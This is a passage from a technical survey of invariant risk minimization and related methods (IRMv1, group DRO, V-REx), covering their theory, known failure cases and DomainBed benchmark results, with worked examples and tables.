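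The notation w ∘ Φ means that w acts on the output of Φ. The problem is bilevel because each constraint contains its own minimization. The sum in the first line is also necessary because the constraints alone do not prevent poor predictions. A representation that discards everything can satisfy them, since no classifier can then do better than a constant.

For squared error and cross-entropy, the best prediction from a representation is the average label given its features. The constraint then amounts to

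E[Y_e | Φ(X_e) = h] = E[Y_e′ | Φ(X_e′) = h]

for every pair of training environments e and e′ and every feature value h that occurs in both. On Colored MNIST, a representation that keeps only shape satisfies this condition, while one that keeps only colour violates it. The condition concerns only the average of Y, so the amount of noise around that average can change. This is why X1 passes in the three-variable example, although it fails the test of invariant causal prediction.

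### From the constraint to IRMv1

Solving the bilevel problem exactly is impractical for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues derive a version that ordinary gradient descent can handle. They first replace the constraint with a penalty:

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e [ R_e(w ∘ Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e) ]

D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

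The squared distance between w and the environment's own best classifier, the obvious choice for D, behaves badly even in the three-variable example. If the representation is (X1, c·X2) and w is (1, 0), the invariant solution is c = 0. For any other c, the environment's regression undoes the scaling. When σ² = 10, its second coefficient is 0.909/c, which is about 9 for c = 0.1 and 909 for c = 0.001. The penalty is therefore zero at c = 0 but very large for c close to 0. It also shrinks as c grows, so gradient descent would move away from the invariant solution.

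A better penalty avoids computing the best classifier. For squared error, w is optimal exactly when it satisfies the normal equations of linear regression:

E[Φ(X_e)Φ(X_e)ᵀ]·w = E[Φ(X_e)Y_e]

The team uses the squared difference between the two sides as the penalty. In the example, the penalty is c²σ⁴, or 100c² in one environment and 400c² in the other. Both are smooth curves with their minimum at c = 0.

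Multiplying Φ by a small number and dividing w by the same number shrinks this penalty towards zero without changing the predictions. Fixing w in advance prevents this, and it loses no generality because Φ can absorb any invertible change to the classifier. "Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that for linear models w can even be a single number. A linear predictor v satisfies the invariance condition for some representation exactly when v·∇R_e(v) = 0 in every environment, so w can be 1 and Φ can output the prediction itself.

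Up to a constant factor, the penalty is then the square of a derivative that one can compute for any loss. The result is IRMv1:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ·(d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. For ERM's solution to the three-variable example, it is +0.59 when σ² = 10 and −0.59 when σ² = 20, so the outputs are too large for the first environment and too small for the second. The derivative is zero in both environments for only two linear predictors, X1 and the constant zero. The constant has a total error of 60, against 30 for X1, so minimizing the first term of the objective selects X1.

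The weight λ has to be large because ERM's solution has a total error of only 1.9 and a total penalty of 0.69. λ must exceed about 41 before the objective is lower for X1 alone than for ERM's solution. The example code in the paper weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error. Even with that weight, the best solution for these two environments would give X2 a coefficient of about 0.055, because the penalty is very flat near zero.

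IRMv1 trains on small random batches. Squaring the derivative from a single batch would overstate the penalty, because noise also has a positive square, so IRMv1 multiplies the derivatives from two independent batches. Its objective is nonconvex even for linear models, so the result can depend on the starting point.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) replace the penalty with a game between environments. Training looks for a Nash equilibrium, where no environment can reduce its own loss by changing only its own choice. They prove that these equilibria correspond to the invariant predictors, even for nonlinear models. In their experiments, accuracy was similar to or better than IRM's and varied much less between runs.

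### How many environments IRM needs

A predictor that is invariant across the training environments may still fail in others, so Arjovsky and colleagues specify which other environments they consider. An environment may change any variable's mechanism, provided that the average of Y given its direct causes stays the same, the noise in Y stays within a finite range and no variable causes itself, directly or indirectly. A predictor is invariant across all such environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y.

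The paper's Theorem 9 states when invariance in training extends to this whole set. It assumes that the label is a linear function of some hidden features plus independent noise. The learner sees only a linear mixture of these features with other, possibly spurious ones, and some linear map must be able to recover the good features from the mixture. If the input has d dimensions and the representation has rank r (it keeps r independent dimensions), the theorem requires more than

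d − r + d/r

training environments. With 100 input dimensions, that means more than 100 environments for a representation of rank 10, and more than 52 for one of rank 50. A representation that discards less therefore needs fewer environments.

The environments must also differ enough that each one rules out solutions the others allow. "Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that almost every collection of environments meets this condition. Two random halves of one dataset do not meet it, however, and a split by some other variable may destroy the invariance the learner is supposed to find.

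The theorem gives a sufficient number of environments, which is often far more than necessary. In the three-variable example it requires more than three, though two are enough. The team could not formulate a comparable condition for nonlinear representations, so the theorem does not cover neural networks. Later papers constructed cases in which IRM fails.

### IRM on Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on linear simulations that extend the three-variable example to 20 inputs, in some cases with hidden variables that affect both the inputs and Y. IRM's coefficient estimates were usually orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction was again conservative and rejected most of the true causes.

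Colored MNIST was the test with a neural network. The team trained each model ten times and averaged the results.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered training accuracy by 16.6 points and raised accuracy in the test environment by almost 50 points. A loss in training accuracy was unavoidable, since no model that ignores colour can exceed 75%. IRM still scored about six points below the greyscale model. In a plot of the average label against the network's output, the curves for the different environments nearly coincided, except at the most extreme outputs. Few examples have such outputs, so small differences between environments are hard to detect there.

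The result is encouraging but comes from a favourable case. The shapes have the same distribution in every environment, so, as the team notes, a method that aligns each class's features across environments could in principle do equally well. The choice of settings also benefited from the test environment. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) reused IRM's settings for their own method and marked results of this kind as tuned on the test set.

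### Group DRO

Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst-off group. A simple version would find the group with the highest loss, train on that group alone for one step and repeat. An earlier algorithm chose the worst group at every step in this way, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm gives every group g a weight q_g, with the weights summing to 1, and adjusts them gradually. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out the steps:

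1. Pick a group at random, and an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η·ℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss and η is a step size. Then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, with a length proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, η is 0.1, and the loss is 2 in one group and 0.1 in the others. After one update per group, the high-loss group has a weight of 0.29. After ten, it has a weight of 0.69 if the losses stay the same. In practice, its loss falls as the group gets more weight in training, and the weights settle. For convex losses, the team proves that the gap to the best possible worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

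Implementations usually process examples in batches and update each group's weight using that group's average loss in the batch, as *CTC-DRO* (2025) describes. *STaR-DRO* (2026) instead keeps a running average of each group's loss and divides it by the average over the groups in the batch, so that high losses from early in training do not distort the later weights.

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM and with a simpler remedy, sampling every group equally often. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" and "nobody" are a spurious feature because the people who wrote the contradictions often used them. The table gives worst-group accuracies after the team tuned each method on validation data with group annotations.

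| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than with ERM. Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but failed on MultiNLI, apparently because it gave too much weight to the rarest group. Group DRO can avoid this because it weights groups by their losses instead of their sizes.

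These results are consistent with the argument that worst-case training cannot find an invariance, because they depend on a different partition of the data. When Krueger and colleagues applied worst-case training to the two training environments of Colored MNIST, test accuracy was only 22.3%, because colour is the better predictor in both. If the same images were divided into four groups by label and colour, the colour rule would always be wrong in two of the groups, while shape would be right for 75% of the images in every group. Worst-case training would then favour shape. But forming these groups requires already knowing that colour is the spurious feature.

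### V-REx

Krueger and colleagues keep the environments as they are and change the objective. They assume that the test environment may differ from the training environments in the same direction as those differ from each other, but by more. Worst-case training covers weighted averages of the training risks. Their first method, MM-REx, also allows negative weights, which extrapolate beyond the training environments.

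Colored MNIST shows the effect, with error rates standing in for losses. The colour rule has an error of 0.2 in environment A and 0.1 in environment B. If A has weight 1 + k and B has weight −k, the extrapolated error is

(1 + k)·0.2 − k·0.1 = 0.2 + 0.1k

At k = 7 this is 0.9, which is the colour rule's actual error in the test environment. The shape rule's error is 0.25 in both environments and for every k, so shape is the better choice when k exceeds 0.5.

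The team found a second version simpler and more stable. V-REx adds a penalty on the variance of the training risks:

minimize over θ: Σ_e R_e(θ) + β·Var(R_1(θ), …, R_m(θ))

m is the number of training environments. With β = 0, this is ERM on environments of equal size. As β grows, the training risks must become more equal, even if that raises the risk in the easiest environment.

Equal risks can be enough to identify causes. Suppose that experiments set one variable in a linear model with fixed noise to different values. If the predictor has the wrong coefficient for that variable, its risk is a quadratic function of the chosen value. A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, so the risks cannot all be equal at three different values. The team uses this to prove that three experiments per variable are enough to identify all the causal coefficients.

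With IRM's settings, V-REx reached 68.7% in the test environment of Colored MNIST, about the same as IRM. V-REx did better than IRM in all three variants where the mix of digits or colour shades also changed between the training environments. Both methods were also tested with 340 random combinations of settings for each level of change. When the change was large, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx did so in only 2.0% to 23.7% of trials, depending on the variant.

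V-REx has trouble when the label is noisier in some environments than in others, because even a perfect causal model then has unequal risks. In the three-variable example, the errors are equal only if the bracket in the formula for R(a, b) is zero, which requires a = 0 and b = 1. The prediction is then X2, with an error of 1 in both environments. A strong variance penalty would thus lead the model to use the effect instead of the cause. Krueger and colleagues report the same failure in simulations with varying label noise. In one of them, the average squared error in the coefficients of the effects was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM.

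### When a network fits every training example

All three learners compare losses, or their derivatives, between subsets of the training data. A large network can bring all of these losses close to zero by memorizing the examples, which leaves little difference between subsets to compare. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO models classified almost every training example correctly in every group. On CelebA their worst-group test accuracy was 41.1%, the same as ERM's.

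Group DRO worked once regularization kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty. Early stopping worked about as well. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped.

Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than large ones. The remedy was to add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable constant, so that training puts more weight on small groups. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

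The penalties in IRMv1 and V-REx both vanish when the network fits the training data. Krueger and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST with ERM alone until it fit the data, and both penalties fell to very low values although neither was part of the objective. The timing of the penalty is therefore critical. If it is strong from the start, the network learns a constant prediction because it has no useful features yet, and if it comes too late, the network has already memorized the examples.

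On Colored MNIST, the best time to increase the penalty was after about 100 passes through the data, when the gap between training and validation accuracy began to widen. Measuring that gap doesn't require access to the test environment, but the team derived this timing rule from Colored MNIST and had not yet tested it elsewhere. On the web page for the IRM paper, Arjovsky and colleagues later wrote that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem", though they thought it too early to give up.

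## Where the theory of invariant risk minimization fails, 2020 to 2026

Arjovsky and colleagues' Theorem 9 does not cover neural networks or settings with fewer environments than it requires. Later papers studied both cases, with results mostly unfavorable to IRM, and some questioned whether an invariant predictor is the right goal.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which each example arises in three steps:

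1. The label y is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise.
2. The invariant features z_c follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c². The spurious features z_e follow one with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e².
3. A function f combines all the features into the input x. Different features always give different inputs, so a learner could in principle recover them.

Only μ_e and σ_e depend on the environment. The learner receives unlimited examples, each labeled with its environment, so any failure comes from the objective rather than a shortage of data.

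If f is linear, the result depends on whether there are more environments than spurious dimensions, d_e. If there are, every useful linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features, except in degenerate cases. With d_e or fewer environments whose means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint. IRM selects it because it has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor.

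For example, suppose two spurious features each have variance 1, and their means for label +1 are (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in the other. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both, so IRM treats the sum as invariant. Now add one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and make both labels equally likely.

| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy if the spurious means change sign |
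|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of spurious features | 98% | 2% |
| Both | 99% | 7% |

IRM selects the predictor in the last row because it has the lowest training risk. A third environment with means (2, −1) would rule it out, since the sum would have mean 1 in that environment.

With 10 invariant and 90 spurious dimensions, Theorem 9 requires more than 100 environments, while Rosenfeld and colleagues' result requires more than 90. The difference is larger for images, because Theorem 9's minimum grows with the number of pixels. Few datasets come close to that minimum. The chest X-rays in Zech and colleagues' study came from three hospitals, which would be enough for two spurious dimensions.

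### A representation that only looks invariant

For a nonlinear f, Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around each training environment's spurious mean for each label. They construct a representation that outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the classifier makes the same predictions as ERM.

In high dimensions, almost all examples lie about √d_e standard deviations from their mean, where d_e is the number of spurious dimensions, so balls slightly larger than that contain almost all the training data. With 100 spurious dimensions of variance 1, balls of radius 14 leave out at most about four training examples in a million. A predictor can be invariant inside the balls and match ERM outside them. Its IRM penalty shrinks with the square of the fraction of examples outside the balls, so the penalty is practically zero. ERM's predictions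 have lower risk on those few examples, so the IRM objective can even favour this predictor over the truly invariant one.

In a new environment whose spurious means are far from all the training means, almost every example falls outside the balls. With ten training environments and a distance of at least 45, the predictor matches ERM on more than 99.9% of examples. If the spurious correlation also reverses strongly enough, the predictor's error exceeds 97%. V-REx and several related objectives fail under the same construction.

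This proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the proof also needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorize where the training data lie. In Colored MNIST, every environment contains the same kinds of image in different proportions, so there is no empty region where the representation could switch to ERM's predictions.

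### How IRMv1 differs from full IRM

IRMv1 can fail in a different way even when the environments overlap, as Kamath and colleagues show by reducing Colored MNIST to two bits. The label Y, the shape X1 and the colour X2 are each +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label with probability α in every environment, and colour disagrees with probability β, which varies between environments. With the original values (α = 0.25, β = 0.2 and 0.1), IRMv1 with a very large penalty weight finds the predictor that uses only shape. It fails when shape is more reliable, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 and 0.25.

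Let a be the predictor's output when shape and colour are both +1, and b its output when shape is +1 and colour is −1. Reversing both bits reverses the sign of the output. A predictor that ignores colour has a = b. For squared error, IRMv1's penalty is zero when the prediction f satisfies E[f²] = E[f·Y] in each environment, which here means

(0.9 − 0.8β)·a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)·b² = (0.9 − β)·a + (β − 0.1)·b

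Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for the other leaves

(b − a)·(0.8·(a + b) − 1) = 0

One possibility is a = b, in which case both are 0 or both are 0.8. The other is a + b = 1.25, which gives 0.956 and 0.294 in either order. So four predictors pass IRMv1's test, and two of them use colour. IRMv1 selects the one with the lowest training loss. (The losses below are half the squared error.)

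| Method | a | b | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Test loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large penalty weight | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does. Its output of 0.29 for conflicting bits is too low in both environments, where the best values are 0.38 and 0.50. Its output of 0.96 for agreeing bits is slightly too high. IRMv1 only checks whether scaling all the outputs together would reduce the loss, and in that check the two errors cancel. Full IRM rejects this predictor because it allows any function of the representation, which could correct each output separately.

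Adding any number of training environments with β below 0.28 does not change the result. Raising the penalty weight makes the result worse and moves the solution steadily from ERM's predictor towards the one in the last row.

The practical harm in this example is limited because all three predictors give the label that shape indicates. They are therefore 90% accurate in every environment and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these probabilities, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

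Full IRM can also fail. In another of the paper's examples, two features each have an invariant relation to the label, but no invariant predictor uses both. The first feature's loss is always 0.47, and the second's is 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ depends on the environment. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second feature, which has the higher loss wherever θ is positive.

Exact constraints are also sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. In a version with three training environments, changing them by at most 0.005, as sampling noise might, left the constant zero as the only predictor that satisfied IRMv1's constraint exactly. Using a moderate penalty weight instead reduces this sensitivity.

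### Repairs and what they assume

One repair addresses sampling noise. As Kamath and colleagues describe it, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) requires IRMv1's constraint to hold only approximately and bounds the number of examples needed to come close to the solution for unlimited data. This repair does not help in the two-bit example, where the solution for unlimited data is itself wrong. The paper also argues that IRM can beat ERM only if the environments overlap substantially.

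Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) added an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation keeps. This can remove a spurious feature the predictor doesn't need. But it doesn't favor the invariant feature over the sum of spurious features in the earlier example, because each is a single number and the sum predicts better. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, tested the method on photographs of cats and dogs in changing surroundings. It averaged 61.0% accuracy against ERM's 62.4%, but the results varied too much between runs to rank the two.

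Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, replace the constraint itself. IRM requires the average label for a given output to be the same in every environment. Their "reciprocal twin" of IRM requires the average output for a given label to be the same. In its practical version, E[f·Y] must be equal across environments. In the two-bit example, this means that

(0.9 − β)·a + (β − 0.1)·b

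must have the same value for both values of β, which is possible only if a = b. Minimizing the error then gives 0.8, the correct solution. For linear problems, they prove that the method removes every spurious feature if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments differ enough. Unlike Rosenfeld and colleagues' result, the proof does not need normally distributed features.

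The repair solves the example on which IRMv1 fails, but it assumes that the labels have the same distribution in every environment. The three-variable example that Arjovsky and colleagues used to explain IRM, which IRM solves, breaks this assumption because the variance of Y changes with σ². In that example, E[X1·Y] is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the new constraint rules out X1, the true cause. The best predictor that satisfies the constraint is the constant zero.

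Huh and Baidya also change how the constraint is enforced during training. An ordinary penalty enforces a constraint exactly only as its weight grows without limit, which makes training slow and unstable. They instead use the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a term that accumulates the remaining violation from step to step, so a moderate weight is enough. The method still assumes that the constraint describes the right predictor.

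Better optimization also doesn't determine which settings to use. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method on the original Colored MNIST, with random settings rather than ones chosen using the test environment. Overall, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the IRMv1 network with the best value of the training objective did notably worse in the test environment than a constant prediction of zero.

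### Shrinking a spurious feature or removing it

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) examines what happens to a feature when a penalty correctly targets it and grows stronger. The paper uses Landau theory from physics, which explains how a magnet loses its magnetization by studying the lowest-power terms in a formula for its energy.

In their simplest model, a feature's influence on the prediction is the product of two weights, w and θ. When both are small, the benefit of using the feature is proportional to wθ. A penalty proportional to w² can outweigh that benefit even near zero, so a strong enough one removes the feature completely. A penalty proportional to (wθ)² becomes negligible beside the benefit as the weights shrink, so it can reduce the feature's influence but never eliminate it. The influence left at the end of training is

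(|a| − √(μ·(μ + λ₂·γ))) / (m + λ₄·γ)

or zero if the numerator is negative. Here a is the strength of the feature's relation to the label, μ the usual penalty on large weights, m the curvature of the loss, and γ the feature's sensitivity to the environment. λ₂ and λ₄ are the strengths of the first and second kinds of penalty.

When a = 0.5, μ = 0.1, m = 1 and γ = 1, the influence is 0.4 without an invariance penalty. Setting λ₄ to 9 reduces it to 0.04, while setting λ₂ to 2.4 reduces it to zero. An equally predictive feature with γ = 0.1 keeps a nonzero influence until λ₂ reaches 24, so any λ₂ between 2.4 and 24 removes the sensitive feature and keeps the stable one.

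Near zero, V-REx and IRMv1 act mainly like the second kind of penalty. V-REx shrinks spurious features gradually. IRMv1 also has terms that can make a feature's influence rise and fall as the penalty weight increases, with sharp drops at high weights. This fits the three-variable example, in which a penalty weight of 100,000 still left a small coefficient on the spurious variable. Penalties that match the average features of different environments act like the first kind.

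Small networks, including some trained on an MNIST-based task, broadly followed these predictions. In the two-weight model, the penalties damaged stable features earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. The theory assumes that the network has already separated its features. The penalties that worked best used the true values of γ, but Wang and colleagues note that a finite number of environments cannot determine those values without further assumptions.

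### When the discarded features would have helped

A method that finds the invariant predictor may still discard useful information. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, give a condition under which the invariant predictor nevertheless has the lowest worst-case risk. Every environment where the model might be used must have a possible variant in which the rest of the input doesn't improve prediction once the invariant features are known.

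They illustrate this with a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could reproduce the wind and light in a studio with a plain background, where only the dog's appearance would indicate the label. If the model will only see animals in their natural habitats, no such environment exists, so the background always helps predict the label and ignoring it lowers accuracy.

Choraria and colleagues consider causes whose effects vary. In their example, the target is

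y = x1 + c·x2 + noise

where c is 1 in some environments and −1 in others. All three terms have variance σ². IRM discards x2 because its effect changes sign, which leaves a squared error of 2σ². If someone first separates the environments by c and trains a model on each part, x2 becomes invariant within each part and the error falls to σ². The user must know which part a new environment resembles, and without such knowledge the number of possible partitions grows exponentially with the number of environments.

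The team tested the idea on house prices, with the decade of construction as the environment. They trained the models on houses built before 1970 and used them to predict the prices of later ones.

| Method | Construction years in training | Average error | Error in the worst decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| ERM | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
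| IRM | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |

Leaving out the oldest houses lowered the average error by 0.095 for IRM and by 0.044 for ERM. Without those houses, the two methods had almost the same average error, and IRM's advantage was mainly in the worst decade.

A non-causal feature can also be useful when a cause is missing from the data. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use this example:

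Y = C1 + C2 + noise

X = C1 − C2 + noise

All four independent quantities have variance 1, and C1 is unobserved. X does not cause Y, but it carries information about C1. A predictor that uses only C2 has a squared error of 2, and adding X lowers it to 1.5. If a new environment adds noise to X, including X gives a larger error than using C2 alone once the variance of the added noise exceeds 2. If the mean of C1 changes between environments, no set of observed variables is invariant, so a method that requires invariance has no variables to use.

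Zuo and Wang therefore choose the variables separately for each environment. They fit a predictor for each candidate set on the pooled training data and measure its error in each training environment. They then learn a rule that uses summaries of an environment's unlabelled inputs, such as variances and correlations, to select a set. The rule cannot distinguish extra noise in C1, which makes X more useful, from extra noise in X, which makes X less useful, because both produce the same distribution of inputs.

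Invariant causal prediction found no invariant set in data on hourly bike rentals in Washington and predicted a constant. Each of 730 days was an environment, and the inputs were four weather variables. Its squared error was 47.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary least squares and 33.8 for the adaptive method. A model whose coefficients could all vary with the day's summary had a lower error, 30.4. On census data about income, the adaptive method's advantage over least squares was small compared with the variation between test sets.

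The balance changes when people can manipulate the features. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour. Customers who learn the formula can install safety features, which lowers their real risk, or choose a different colour, which lowers only the prediction.

The paper recommends predicting from the "stable blanket", which contains the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. It excludes any effect that customers can manipulate and everything that such an effect influences. The paper proves that this predictor is at least as accurate as one based on the direct causes alone, whatever the customers do. If manipulation can be strong enough to make the excluded variables uninformative, no predictor has a lower worst-case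 risk. This requirement on the strength of manipulation resembles Koyama and Yamaguchi's condition.

Without it, an invariant set can be a poor choice. Let Y be a fair coin flip and X2 an effect of Y that people can manipulate. X1 equals Y when X2 is 0, and differs from Y with probability 0.1 when X2 is 1. The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor always outputs 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. Although the relation between X1 and Y varies with X2, a predictor based on X1 has a squared error of at most 0.09, however people manipulate X2.

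### How many environments and examples

Rosenfeld and colleagues require more than d_e environments when the spurious means can vary freely. Far fewer may be enough if the means vary according to a simple rule. Kamath and colleagues consider a finite set of inputs and labels whose probabilities depend on a parameter, such as β in the two-bit example. If the dependence is analytic (locally described by a power series), almost any two environments are enough to determine which representations are invariant across the whole family. If it is only continuous, even infinitely many environments from one part of the parameter's range may not be enough.

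These results assume unlimited examples from each environment. Zuo and Wang instead bound how much worse their learned selection rule can be than the best rule of its kind, given m training environments with n examples each:

4·r_m + 2B·√(ln(1/δ) / (2m)) + 2·a_n

Here r_m measures the flexibility of the rules, B is the largest possible loss, and a_n is the error in estimating risks from n examples. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ if training finds the best-fitting rule and the training and test environments come from the same distribution. With B = 1 and 95% confidence, the middle term is 0.55 for 20 environments and 0.09 for 730. More examples per environment reduce only the last term.

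Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, drops that last assumption and gives a bound with two terms. The first shrinks as the total number of examples grows, but it appears too optimistic because the proof multiplies the deviation by the number of examples and does not also multiply the change that replacing one environment can cause.

The second term does not depend on that step, and more examples from the same environments do not reduce it. It is about 2.8 times the largest possible loss, multiplied by the average distance between the training and test distributions, measured on a scale from 0 to 0.83. Once the average distance exceeds 0.35, this term alone is larger than the largest possible loss, so the bound provides no guarantee.

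## How methods given environments compare with standard training, 2020 to 2026

The theory does not establish how well IRM and related methods work on real data, where there are usually only a few environments and nobody knows exactly what varies between them. Since 2020, several large comparisons have tested this, and in most of them no method that uses environment labels clearly beats ERM. One explanation is that the methods work only in simple examples. Another is that most of the datasets contain no spurious correlation that reverses, so removing spurious correlations does not help.

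### DomainBed

Early papers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, which made their results hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed called DomainBed. Domain generalization means training in several environments, or "domains", and making predictions in a new one.

DomainBed has seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are artificial. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the environments are image styles, such as photographs and sketches. In VLCS, the environments are four older photo collections, and in Terra Incognita, four of Beery and colleagues' camera-trap locations.

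The first release compared nine algorithms. Three were ERM, IRM and group DRO, and group DRO treated each environment as a group. CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN make the network's features similarly distributed across environments. CORAL, for example, matches their means and covariances. Mixup trains on blends of images from different environments, and MLDG simulates transfer between environments during training.

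The procedure had four steps:

1. Hide one environment for testing. Use 80% of the data in each of the others for training and keep 20% for validation.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, and train a network with each.
3. Select one of the 20 and measure its accuracy in the hidden environment.
4. Do this for every environment in turn, then repeat the whole study three times with new random choices.

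In total, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks. They compared three rules for the selection in step 3:

- Training-domain validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on the pooled validation data from the training environments. It assumes that the test environment resembles them.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out each training environment in turn, picks the hyperparameters that work best on the held-out ones, and retrains on all of them. It assumes that the training and test environments come from one larger population of environments.
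- Test-domain validation, or the "oracle", picks the network with the highest accuracy on validation data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark, since a real user would not have the data. They allowed one check per trained network, at the end of training.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for five of the nine algorithms.

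| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than a point under any of the rules. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning, and note that the same improvements might help competing methods.

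The version Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) published under the same title covers 14 algorithms and 58,000 networks. With training-domain validation, average accuracy was 66.6% for ERM, 65.4% for IRM, 65.6% for V-REx, 64.8% for group DRO and 67.5% for CORAL. The paper repeats that no algorithm beat ERM by more than a point under any selection rule, but with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation CORAL beat it by 1.8 points (65.0% to 63.2%). According to the paper, none of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant.

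Changing the network affected accuracy more than changing the algorithm. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised the average accuracy of standard training (ERM) from 62.8% to 66.6%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also caution that broad negative claims hold only for the settings tested.

### Why validation can reject the invariant model

On Colored MNIST, IRM's accuracy depended heavily on the selection rule. With training-domain validation, all nine algorithms in the first release scored between 51.5% and 52.0%. With test-domain validation, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. These scores are averages over three experiments, each with a different environment held out.

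| Algorithm and selection rule | Colour agrees with 90% of test labels | Colour agrees with 80% | Colour agrees with 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training-domain validation | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| IRM, training-domain validation | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| ERM, test-domain validation | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM, test-domain validation | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

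The first two experiments are easy for ERM because the reversed environment is in the training data. If the training environments have 90% and 10% agreement, colour agrees with half of the pooled labels and is useless for prediction. If they have 80% and 10%, it agrees with 45%. ERM therefore learns shape. Only the third experiment, the one Arjovsky and colleagues ran, requires a method to discard a feature that looks useful in the pooled data.

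In that experiment, the validation data have the same spurious correlation as the training data. Consider a model that goes by colour in a random fraction q of the images where colour and shape conflict, and by shape in the rest. Its accuracies, in per cent, are

validation: 75 + 10q

test: 75 − 65q

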